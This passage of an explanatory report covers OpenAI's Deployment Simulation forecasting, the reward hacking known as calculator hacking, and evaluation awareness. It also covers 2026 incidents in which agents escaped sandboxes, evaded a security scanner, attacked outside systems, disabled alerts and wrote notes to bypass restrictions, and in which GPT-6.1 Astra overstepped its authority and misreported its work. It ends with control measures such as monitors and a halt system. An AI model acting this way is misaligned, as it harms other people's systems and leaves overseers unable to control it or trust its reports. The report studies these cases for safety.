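Finally, researchers can check whether the behaviour returns in the next model. Mentions of goblins returned in a model that had never had the Nerdy prompt, which points to training. A fault in serving software should disappear once somebody repairs it, but until then it can affect new models as well as old ones. Faulty instructions can also carry over to new models, and can become a training problem if answers written under them enter the next model's SFT data, as mentions of goblins did.

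## Predicting a new model's misbehaviour before release

When an update goes wrong, the developer has to find the cause while people are still using the model. OpenAI has tried to catch faults earlier with a method called Deployment Simulation, which replays old conversations with a new model and counts how often it misbehaves. OpenAI tested the method partly on a fault it had missed in GPT-5.1.

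### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version of GPT-5.1 that reasons before it answers, sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator and then behaved as if it had searched the web. A user who believed this might trust the answer more. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that this behaviour, called calculator hacking, had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the GPT-5 models the company studied.

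OpenAI classes the model's superficial use of its search tool as a form of reward hacking. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, write that the model "learned to invoke search superficially", which suggests that training rewarded calls to the search tool whether or not they were useful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company's report on that model's safety tests, labels the behaviour "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The model probably had to cite sources after a real search but not after a calculation.

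A hypothetical reward shows how those two pressures could combine. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, any use of the browser adds 0.1, and citation mistakes after a real search subtract 0.05 on average. The total is 1 if the model answers directly, 1.05 if it searches first, and 1.1 if it uses the browser to do a sum first. RL would favour doing the sum, even though it doesn't help the user.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models on a range of coding and other tasks and found that all of them exploited flaws in the instructions or scoring. RL training for reasoning substantially increased how often they did so.

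OpenAI was not tracking calculator hacking when it released GPT-5.1. By December 2025, it was monitoring models' private reasoning in large samples of A/B-test traffic. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), this monitoring flagged GPT-5.1 Thinking as deceptive 7.7% of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking 1.6%. These figures included reward hacking, made-up facts and false claims about tools.

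Deception rose on two of OpenAI's artificial tests between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It increased from 17.6% to 25.6% on coding tasks designed to be impossible, and from 34.3% to 88.8% on questions about missing images that required a strict answer format. The second increase occurred partly because the model obeyed instructions such as to output only an integer. On a test built from real prompts that had previously led to deception, the rate fell from 11.8% to 5.4%. Artificial tests can reveal weaknesses, but these two would have been a poor guide to whether users would encounter more or less deception.

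### Replaying conversations with the candidate model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's alternative. Two of the researchers, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, had also worked on the 2024 experiments that rewarded models for approval from simulated users. The new method has five steps:

1. The researchers take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
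2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Grader models count the known kinds. If 20 of 200,000 replies contain harassment, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.
5. After release, the same graders examine real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the rates with the forecasts.

Most safety tests have no equivalent of the fifth step. They produce a score that a developer can compare with an earlier one, but not a prediction that can turn out to be wrong. With this method, researchers also don't have to write prompts for every fault they can think of, because users have already supplied the situations.

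The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were Thinking models. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, help with violence, or encouragement of delusions or emotional dependence. The other nine include calculator hacking, lying about tools and making up facts. None covers flattery in general, for which OpenAI had no required test in April 2025.

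The sample excludes business accounts, developers who use the models through their own software, the coding assistant Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who has not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The results therefore apply best to ordinary chat. The forecast could miss a common fault if it appears mainly in long coding sessions or confidential business documents.

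### How close the forecasts came

The researchers compared 60 of their forecasts, covering GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, with the real rates. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, which would mean predicting 15 or 6.7 per 100,000 when the real rate was 10. Forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, so any method that gets the rough order right will show a strong correlation.

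A developer also wants to know whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. That test covers nine of the harmful-content categories, giving 27 cases over three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

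Three of the difficult prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremist content, where the test found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Leaving out extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. The simulation detected changes that the difficult prompts could not, but its extremism forecasts rested on very few replies. A rate of 1.3 per 100,000 is only two or three replies in a sample of 200,000.

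Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. Excluding the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 17 of 24 and the difficult prompts in 16. Many of the smaller changes may be noise that no test could predict, so the larger changes are a fairer comparison, but there are only ten of them, which is too few to show how much better the simulation is.

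### No clear gain over assuming the old rate

The simulation also had to beat a much cheaper method, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, it did not do so overall. These are some of its best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
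| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast was closer to the real rate than the old rate was in the first three rows, and further from it in the last four. The forecast did well in the first row, where lying about tools had become three times as common and the simulation predicted nearly all of the increase. It did worst on calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast, with about 352,000 cases per billion replies instead of about 17,000.

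The figure for emotional reliance is also worrying after the experience with GPT-4o. This behaviour became two and a half times as common, though it was forecast to become slightly less common. Before release, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.4 did better than earlier models in simulated long conversations about mental health.

To compare the two methods formally, Williams and colleagues used a score that penalises a forecast for making the observed result surprising. For rare behaviour, the penalty per reply is approximately:

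p − q log p

where p is the forecast rate and q is the real rate, both written as fractions. The penalty is lowest when p equals q. For calculator hacking, the simulation's penalty exceeded that of the old rate by about:

0.000352 × log(11.0 / 1.7) − 0.000093 ≈ 0.00056

The difference is about 40 times the simulation's advantage on extremism, though it looks tiny because the behaviour is rare. Common behaviours affect the score far more than rare ones do, even when the rare ones are much more dangerous.

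The simulation had a lower penalty than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The test gave p = 0.66, meaning that if the sign of each category's difference were random, about two-thirds of the time the average difference would be at least as favourable to the simulation as the one observed. The study therefore provides no evidence that the simulation was better overall.

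The average depends heavily on a few categories, so it doesn't show that the simulation is useless. The simulation lost more on made-up facts and calculator hacking than it gained on lying about tools. Without the made-up facts category, the simulation would have had the better total.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on large changes, which matter most. Its estimate was closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. But this division favours the simulation in the first group, where the old rate is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer also learns which group a category belongs to only after release. OpenAI's public summary gives the result for large changes but not the overall result, and The Decoder's *OpenAI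 researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* likewise reports the 92% success rate (12 of 13) without the overall result.

### Forecasts revised after release

The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026. After OpenAI released the model, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They say that nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day. They then found two mistakes, one in the estimates from difficult prompts and one in an old rate, and corrected both. Each correction made the simulation look worse. The results at each stage were:

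| Stage | Simulation closer than old rate | p | Simulation closer than difficult prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The team made its final forecasts blind, but not entirely before release. The only forecasts it made entirely before release did not reach the usual 5% threshold in either comparison. Williams and colleagues accept that their final result against the difficult prompts is not confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. They published all three stages, which makes these weaknesses much easier to see than in most of the company accounts of failed updates.

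OpenAI also published early estimates in GPT-5.4's system card, as a pilot. It estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. It expected the real rate to be lower, because ChatGPT has safeguards besides the model's own training. The later study counted 63.4 per 100,000, which is higher than the estimate, although the two figures may not be fully comparable because the team had changed its methods in the meantime.

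### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users of the new model say different things, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate the two causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation a second time, on conversations that people had really had with GPT-5.4. The error then splits into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / second run) × (second run / real rate)

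The first factor is the effect of using conversations with the old model, and the second is the effect of the artificial environment. Williams and colleagues found that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8.

The team suspects the main reason was that it ran the model through different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch it says it has since corrected. The mismatch would plausibly affect calculator hacking more than most behaviours, because calculator hacking consists of calls to a browser tool. If the simulated tool works differently, the model may have less opportunity or reason to misuse it.

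The simulation's rates were also consistently off in some categories. It put GPT-5.2's own harassment rate at 37.6 per 100,000, when the real figure was 56.0. One possible remedy is to use the simulation only to estimate the change between models and apply that change to the old real rate. For harassment, this gives:

56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 ≈ 54.4

The corrected forecast is much closer to the real 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. But the same correction makes the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing worse, lowering it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the real rate was 11.4. The team would have to test such a correction on future releases.

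Behaviour also changes while a model is in use. In the typical category, rates varied more during one model's time in ChatGPT than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. System-prompt updates may explain some of this. A forecast for launch day can therefore become outdated even if the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues think that using only the most recent conversations would help.

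### Finding faults that nobody has listed

The audit in the third step is meant to detect unknown faults. When the researchers applied it retrospectively to a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, it found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have discovered the fault before release. This is the best evidence for the audit, but it concerns only one fault, which was unusually common and which the researchers already knew about.

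The researchers found no new kind of misalignment in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They had assumed that their audit would detect any fault with at least 10 cases in the sample, though they could not verify this for faults they did not know about. On that assumption, they had calculated that a new fault would have to appear in about 0.003% of replies to be reliably detected. At that rate, the sample should contain about 20 cases, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than 10.

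Goblin metaphors became more common in the same models during the same months. They do not appear in the results because the audit tested for misalignment, and a strange metaphor is not misaligned. A simple word count on the simulated replies might have revealed the increase before each release. The method produces realistic replies, but researchers still have to decide what to look for in them.

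### Evaluation awareness

Realistic conversations are also hard for a model to recognise as tests. Recognising a test is called evaluation awareness, and it matters because a model may behave better when it thinks someone is checking. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99 tests out of 100. Misbehaviour would then appear in only 0.01% of tests. OpenAI says evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

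Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in real conversations, simulated ones and several existing tests. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation looked like a test. They also used monitors to check the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will oversee or score it. The table includes two groups of alignment tests, one for scheming (secretly working against what people want) and one for reward hacking.

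| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 76.03% |

Most of the tests were recognisable from obvious clues in their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The separate copy's mistakes about real conversations were often understandable, because some users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

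The difference between the simulation and the older tests is too large for sampling error to explain. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had started itself. In a real forecast, the candidate continues a conversation that an older model started, and a capable model might notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style. The second and third measures also depend on the model writing down what it has noticed, so a model that recognised a test without mentioning it would appear unaware.

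### One reply at a time, and tools that change

The simulation produces only one new reply per conversation, so it would miss behaviour that gets worse over several turns. If the candidate is slightly more flattering than the old model, for example, a user might respond with more personal questions, and each reply could make the next one worse. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, so this limitation may matter less than it seems for the average category. It could still matter for emotional reliance, which develops over time.

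Sessions that involve tools are harder to reproduce, because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and those files will have changed since the original session. Developers cannot safely let an untested model act on live systems, because it could cause the damage they are trying to predict.

OpenAI has another model imitate the tools. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by the company's employees. They gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to tell the real session from the simulated one. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

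GPT-5.4 misbehaved in this environment at rates close to those in real employee sessions. The team also forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper does not report GPT-5.5's actual rates, so the forecast for agents remains untested.

### Tests by outsiders

OpenAI chose the categories, supplied the conversations, ran the simulation and graded the results with its own model. The comparison after release is not an independent check, because the same grader produces both numbers. If the grader detects only half of all cases, the forecast and the measured rate can agree even though both are half the true rate. Some categories also require the grader to read the model's reasoning, and future models may reveal less of it.

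Outsiders cannot repeat the study on the same data because the conversations are private. The researchers therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. They had newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of them. The average forecast based on WildChat was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more in a given category, which is modestly better than chance.

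Sheahan and Carroll report that WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the actual one, although people had written the messages long before that model existed. A developer's rivals or a government could therefore have found this fault once they had access to the model. But estimates from WildChat had errors about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely related to agents, which include calculator hacking, as for the other categories. Two-thirds of WildChat's conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% are just a greeting.

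Outside testers usually cannot see a model's private reasoning either. In the main study, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised WildChat's average error on misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning mattered most when the grader had to judge whether a model was hiding its uncertainty.

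Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that appear in both, their ranking was almost the same as one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. This might mean that everyday faults predict dangerous ones or, more cautiously, that both rankings mostly reflect general quality. They acknowledge that an OpenAI model judging its relatives may be "marking its own homework". Using o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but this doesn't rule out bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

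Even with a better public dataset, outsiders still could not verify which model a chatbot's users are getting, a problem Abraham and Bucknall identified.

### Rare failures at scale

A clean result is hardest to interpret when a service is very large. If a failure has probability p in each reply, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

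(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.03%. At that rate, a billion messages would produce 300,000 failures. ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have sent a billion messages in a week if each had sent two.

| Trials without a failure | Highest rate compatible with the result | Possible failures in a billion messages |
|---|---|---|
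| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 300 |

These are upper limits, and the real number could be zero. But ruling out even one expected failure per billion messages would take about 3 billion trials without a failure, more than the number of messages in question. The limits also depend on the trials resembling real use and the grader catching every failure. If it catches only half, all the limits double.

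OpenAI says its simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate would still appear 5,000 times in a billion messages. This hardly matters if the model asks for needless confirmation or uses a browser to do sums, but even one case of it giving instructions that help someone build a weapon could be too many. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

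Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a good result on such an assessment should increase confidence that a model is safe only if the assessment would reliably have detected a problem. By this standard, Deployment Simulation can support claims about common misbehaviour in chat much better than claims about rare disasters. OpenAI describes it as an addition to adversarial testing rather than a replacement.

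Researchers can study rarer failures by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and every case falls within the riskiest 0.1%. Within that group, the rate is 1 in 10,000, so 100,000 simulated conversations should produce about ten failures. Multiplying the group's rate by 0.001 recovers the overall rate. This makes rare failures practical to measure, but only if researchers know which conversations are risky. Williams and colleagues note that old conversations, however researchers sample them, may not trigger a danger that comes from a new model's new abilities.

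## Training pauses and a withheld model in 2026

Until 2026, OpenAI's safety rules dealt mainly with the decision to release a model. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 barred the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. The framework required safeguards during development only at the next level, "Critical". The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 applied its risk assessments to models deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to those used internally.

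Those rules suited chatbots, which can do little damage before the public talks to them. A model that runs commands and works alone for days can do damage while it is still in training, or while only the developer's staff are using it. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AISI, says that progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, especially because risks now emerge during development. By the time it was published, both OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped some of their training.

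### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company gave some staff monitored access to the model, a practice known as internal deployment, and saw misbehaviour that its tests had missed.

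Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. During an internal test, it got out of its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and posted its results on the public site GitHub. Its user had told it to post them only on the company's Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions, which called for GitHub. On another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and deliberately evaded a security scanner. It disclosed both actions in its reasoning and to the user.

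A model can get past a restriction that used to hold just by trying more times. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a model that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through, compared with 1% for an equally skilled model that tries once.

OpenAI paused internal deployment and made four changes. It built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. It added a monitor that reads the whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something no one would approve. The monitor can stop the session and alert the user. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect what the model did.

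The company then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model ran a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. In another, the model explored other machines and tried to get into some that belonged to other employees, all without a good reason. The low severity rating was lenient, because the shutdown command did no harm only because it failed.

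On 20 July, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since it restored limited access. It presents the episode as support for iterative deployment, because limited use exposed faults that it could correct before giving more people access. The monitoring did work in that sense, but OpenAI published no detection rates, and a replay of known failures gives little evidence of how the safeguards would handle new ones.

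The episode also shows that withdrawing an agent does not undo what it has already done on other people's systems. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method and used it in their own record-setting entries. Rollback is therefore a less complete remedy for an agent than for a flattering chatbot, which a company can replace with the old version.

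### From the August pause to the October restart

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered a more serious incident that same day, 20 July. It found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test earlier in the month. Restricting which employees could use a model would not have prevented the attack, because the agents were taking part in a test.

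On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused RL for two weeks. This training prepares its latest models for release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned RL run and was rewriting its safety framework. According to the company's later post *Path to Astra*, the large run restarted on 28 August. Other work stopped for longer. OpenAI said in August that many tasks involving GPT-6 Astra, then its forthcoming flagship model, would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

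Anthropic took a similar step, pausing its higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks for reward) for several weeks, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month before that post, Anadolu Agency reported the company's disclosure that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during wrongly configured tests. Anthropic has also delayed pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that it made this decision independently of any safety incidents, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

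OpenAI's next pause was wider and followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model in training exploited an incorrect setting and gained limited internet access. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but the 11-day pause ended on 1 October, which fits the later date.

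During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems. According to the company's account, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses they used, and that they had found no easy way to reach the internet without its monitoring detecting them. This does not rule out routes that take more effort, or routes that monitoring would detect only once a model was using them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research also reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

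OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its most capable models on 1 October, but the models now train without live internet access, using a stored collection of web pages instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company will keep this restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that it has not explained what those safeguards would be.

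Training offline protects other people's systems, but a model may then first get access to the live internet after training, when OpenAI's staff start using it. It could behave differently there than it did with saved pages. A similar mismatch probably made OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking inaccurate, and it could also affect what the company learns from offline training.

OpenAI says that its pause hurt its competitive position and that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

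### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, three days before training resumed, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was to succeed GPT-6 Astra, which the company had begun releasing on 3 September. In internal tests, the new model had not reliably stayed within the scope of its authority. There was also concern about how it reported back to the user.

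OpenAI did not define these terms publicly, so researchers gave their own interpretations in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that asking a model to achieve a goal does not permit it to take every action that might help. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said that accurate reporting includes telling the user about actions the model could not complete.

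The two faults are more dangerous together. If an agent deletes files without permission and says so, the user can try to restore them and prevent it from happening again, but if the agent doesn't report the deletion, the user may not find out until they need the files.

OpenAI has published no evidence that RL caused either fault. It has not released the failure rates, the rewards it used, or a comparison with a model trained differently. But RL could plausibly produce both. Suppose that a model meets a restriction it has no authority to bypass. Stopping earns 0, and finishing the task earns 1. Bypassing the restriction lets the model finish 60% of the time, but a checker catches it 20% of the time and subtracts a penalty k. The expected reward for bypassing the restriction is then:

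0.6 − 0.2k

This is positive whenever k is below 3, so the model would still have an incentive to overstep even if the penalty were twice as large as the reward for success. If admitting the overstep makes the checker more likely to notice it, training also favours reports that omit it.

A lack of ability could have similar effects. While working on the long-running model, OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as sessions went on, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. A model that has forgotten a restriction may break it even if it was never rewarded for doing so. The two explanations call for different remedies, since correcting the reward would not help a model remember its instructions.

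The company collects data that could help to separate them. OpenAI counts signs of misalignment throughout RL, according to its *How we measure alignment*, and uses them to investigate how training contributes to worrying behaviour and to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. A graph of oversteps at successive checkpoints would at least show whether they had increased during RL. More evidence may come from Apollo Research, an outside organisation. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.

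Barez and Baronchelli both welcomed the decision to withhold the model. Baronchelli found it odd that people debated the decision, because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the information released so far did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. He was also concerned about groups of agents, because he had found in his research that testing each agent alone is not always enough to predict how they behave together.

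Barez wanted independent oversight of such decisions. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed might not remove the underlying problem, and asked for evidence that any improvement extended beyond those tests. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical of the companies' talk of slowing down, and argued for enforceable, government-led rules.

OpenAI continued to release other models. Its *Safety* news page lists an update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October, GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. GPT-6.1 Astra is not on the list, although GPT-6.1 Sol appears among the company's latest models. The GPT-6.1 models share a version number but may not have the same weights or faults.

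OpenAI has since published system cards for GPT-6.2. They include tests of whether agents bypass explicit refusals and whether models conceal obstacles that kept them from finishing a task. These tests cover areas close to the two where GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. Barez's warning applies to them too, because a good score could come from training on similar situations.

### Disclosing unexplained misbehaviour

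In September OpenAI also adopted a policy of monitoring, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models behave in unexpected or worrying ways. It initially published six cases, and the Polish broadcaster RMF24 describes two of them. In one, an unreleased research model wrote instructions in its own notes that were meant to bypass its usual restrictions, including one to break free from the roles and identities that limit other chatbots. In the other, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking its user, in order to get a citation from a browser.

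OpenAI has since disclosed that an agent turned off security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent had taken the instruction to cover the alerts too. This looks like a misunderstanding, and the file uploads look like a shortcut to finishing a task. The research model's notes are harder to explain. The model may have been imitating the many prompts people have posted online that try to talk chatbots out of their rules. RL might also have strengthened the habit by rewarding sessions in which such notes happened to appear, much as it rewarded answers that mentioned goblins.

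Individual cases cannot show how common a behaviour is, and OpenAI chooses which ones to publish. But even a single case, like the boat that circled a lagoon in 2016, is useful because other developers can learn from it what to test for.

When it announced the policy, OpenAI said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to develop AI responsibly at maximum speed for long. It also said decisions about AI's direction should rest on evidence that people outside the leading companies can examine. Published summaries meet that standard only if outsiders can also see the records behind them.

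California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also accuses the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI says it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one incident can affect several organisations, but both are far larger than the number of cases OpenAI published in September.

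### Safety review before each stage

On 28 September, OpenAI set out new rules for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any RL run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). Ideally, these documents would amount to a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace the practice to safety-critical industries.

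OpenAI calls safety cases a "north star" and accepts that its own are not yet as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because it changes the model at every step, whereas an aircraft's design stays the same while engineers assess it. Evidence about one checkpoint may therefore no longer hold for a later one.

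The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the main measures:

- check training tasks for loopholes, and penalise attempts to exploit them
- keep the model's written reasoning hidden from automatic graders
- measure how often the model recognises tests, and set a level at which this blocks further progress
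- attack the company's own sandboxes with checkpoints from the latest training runs
- store records of what agents do where nobody can alter them
- monitor agents live, and pause a run automatically before it causes harm.

Hiding the reasoning from the grader can help keep it useful to monitors. If a grader lowered the score whenever the reasoning mentioned cheating, RL would reward a model that cheated without mentioning it. Monitors, which rely on the reasoning, would then have less evidence of the cheating, and it could continue.

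Several senior managers review each safety case, and each can veto the run. They include a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). The managers in charge of a run should also be judged on its safety in their performance reviews. After the GPT-4o update, Mowshowitz wanted the people who test a model by hand to have a veto. OpenAI has instead given the veto to people further from the testing, some of whom also have an interest in finishing the run.

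Under the guidelines, developers should also record every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models' answers. Such a record could have helped OpenAI when mentions of goblins spread from one model to the next, because it would have shown which later models had learned from the faulty one, even when nobody knew which words to search for.

These rules apply only to RL training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, extends the approach to the whole life of a model, with a safety review before each stage. The main protections differ because the model can reach more at each stage:

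| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training | Tools in closed environments, without live internet | Sandboxes, virtual machines, and network and cloud boundaries |
| Internal deployment | The wider internet, Slack, company code and internal systems | The model's own alignment, safeguards that block actions, and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever users give it to work with | Safeguards against misuse and misalignment on a large scale |

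OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Internal deployment therefore gets its own review, even if OpenAI never releases the model.

The move from training to internal deployment is probably the hardest to justify. The company loosens the physical limits on the model and relies more on its good behaviour, but most of the evidence for that behaviour comes from tests under tighter limits. A recent OpenAI study unexpectedly found that models that often reasoned about how they would be scored respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests may be more reliable for comparing two models than for estimating how often either will misbehave.

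OpenAI has also built a way to stop a model when these protections fail. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, which the company announced on 9 November. Software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before producing an answer, and any task a model performs as an agent needs an approved safety case. Once a person or a monitoring model triggers a halt, the running model stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, models used in frontier research cannot run until it works again.

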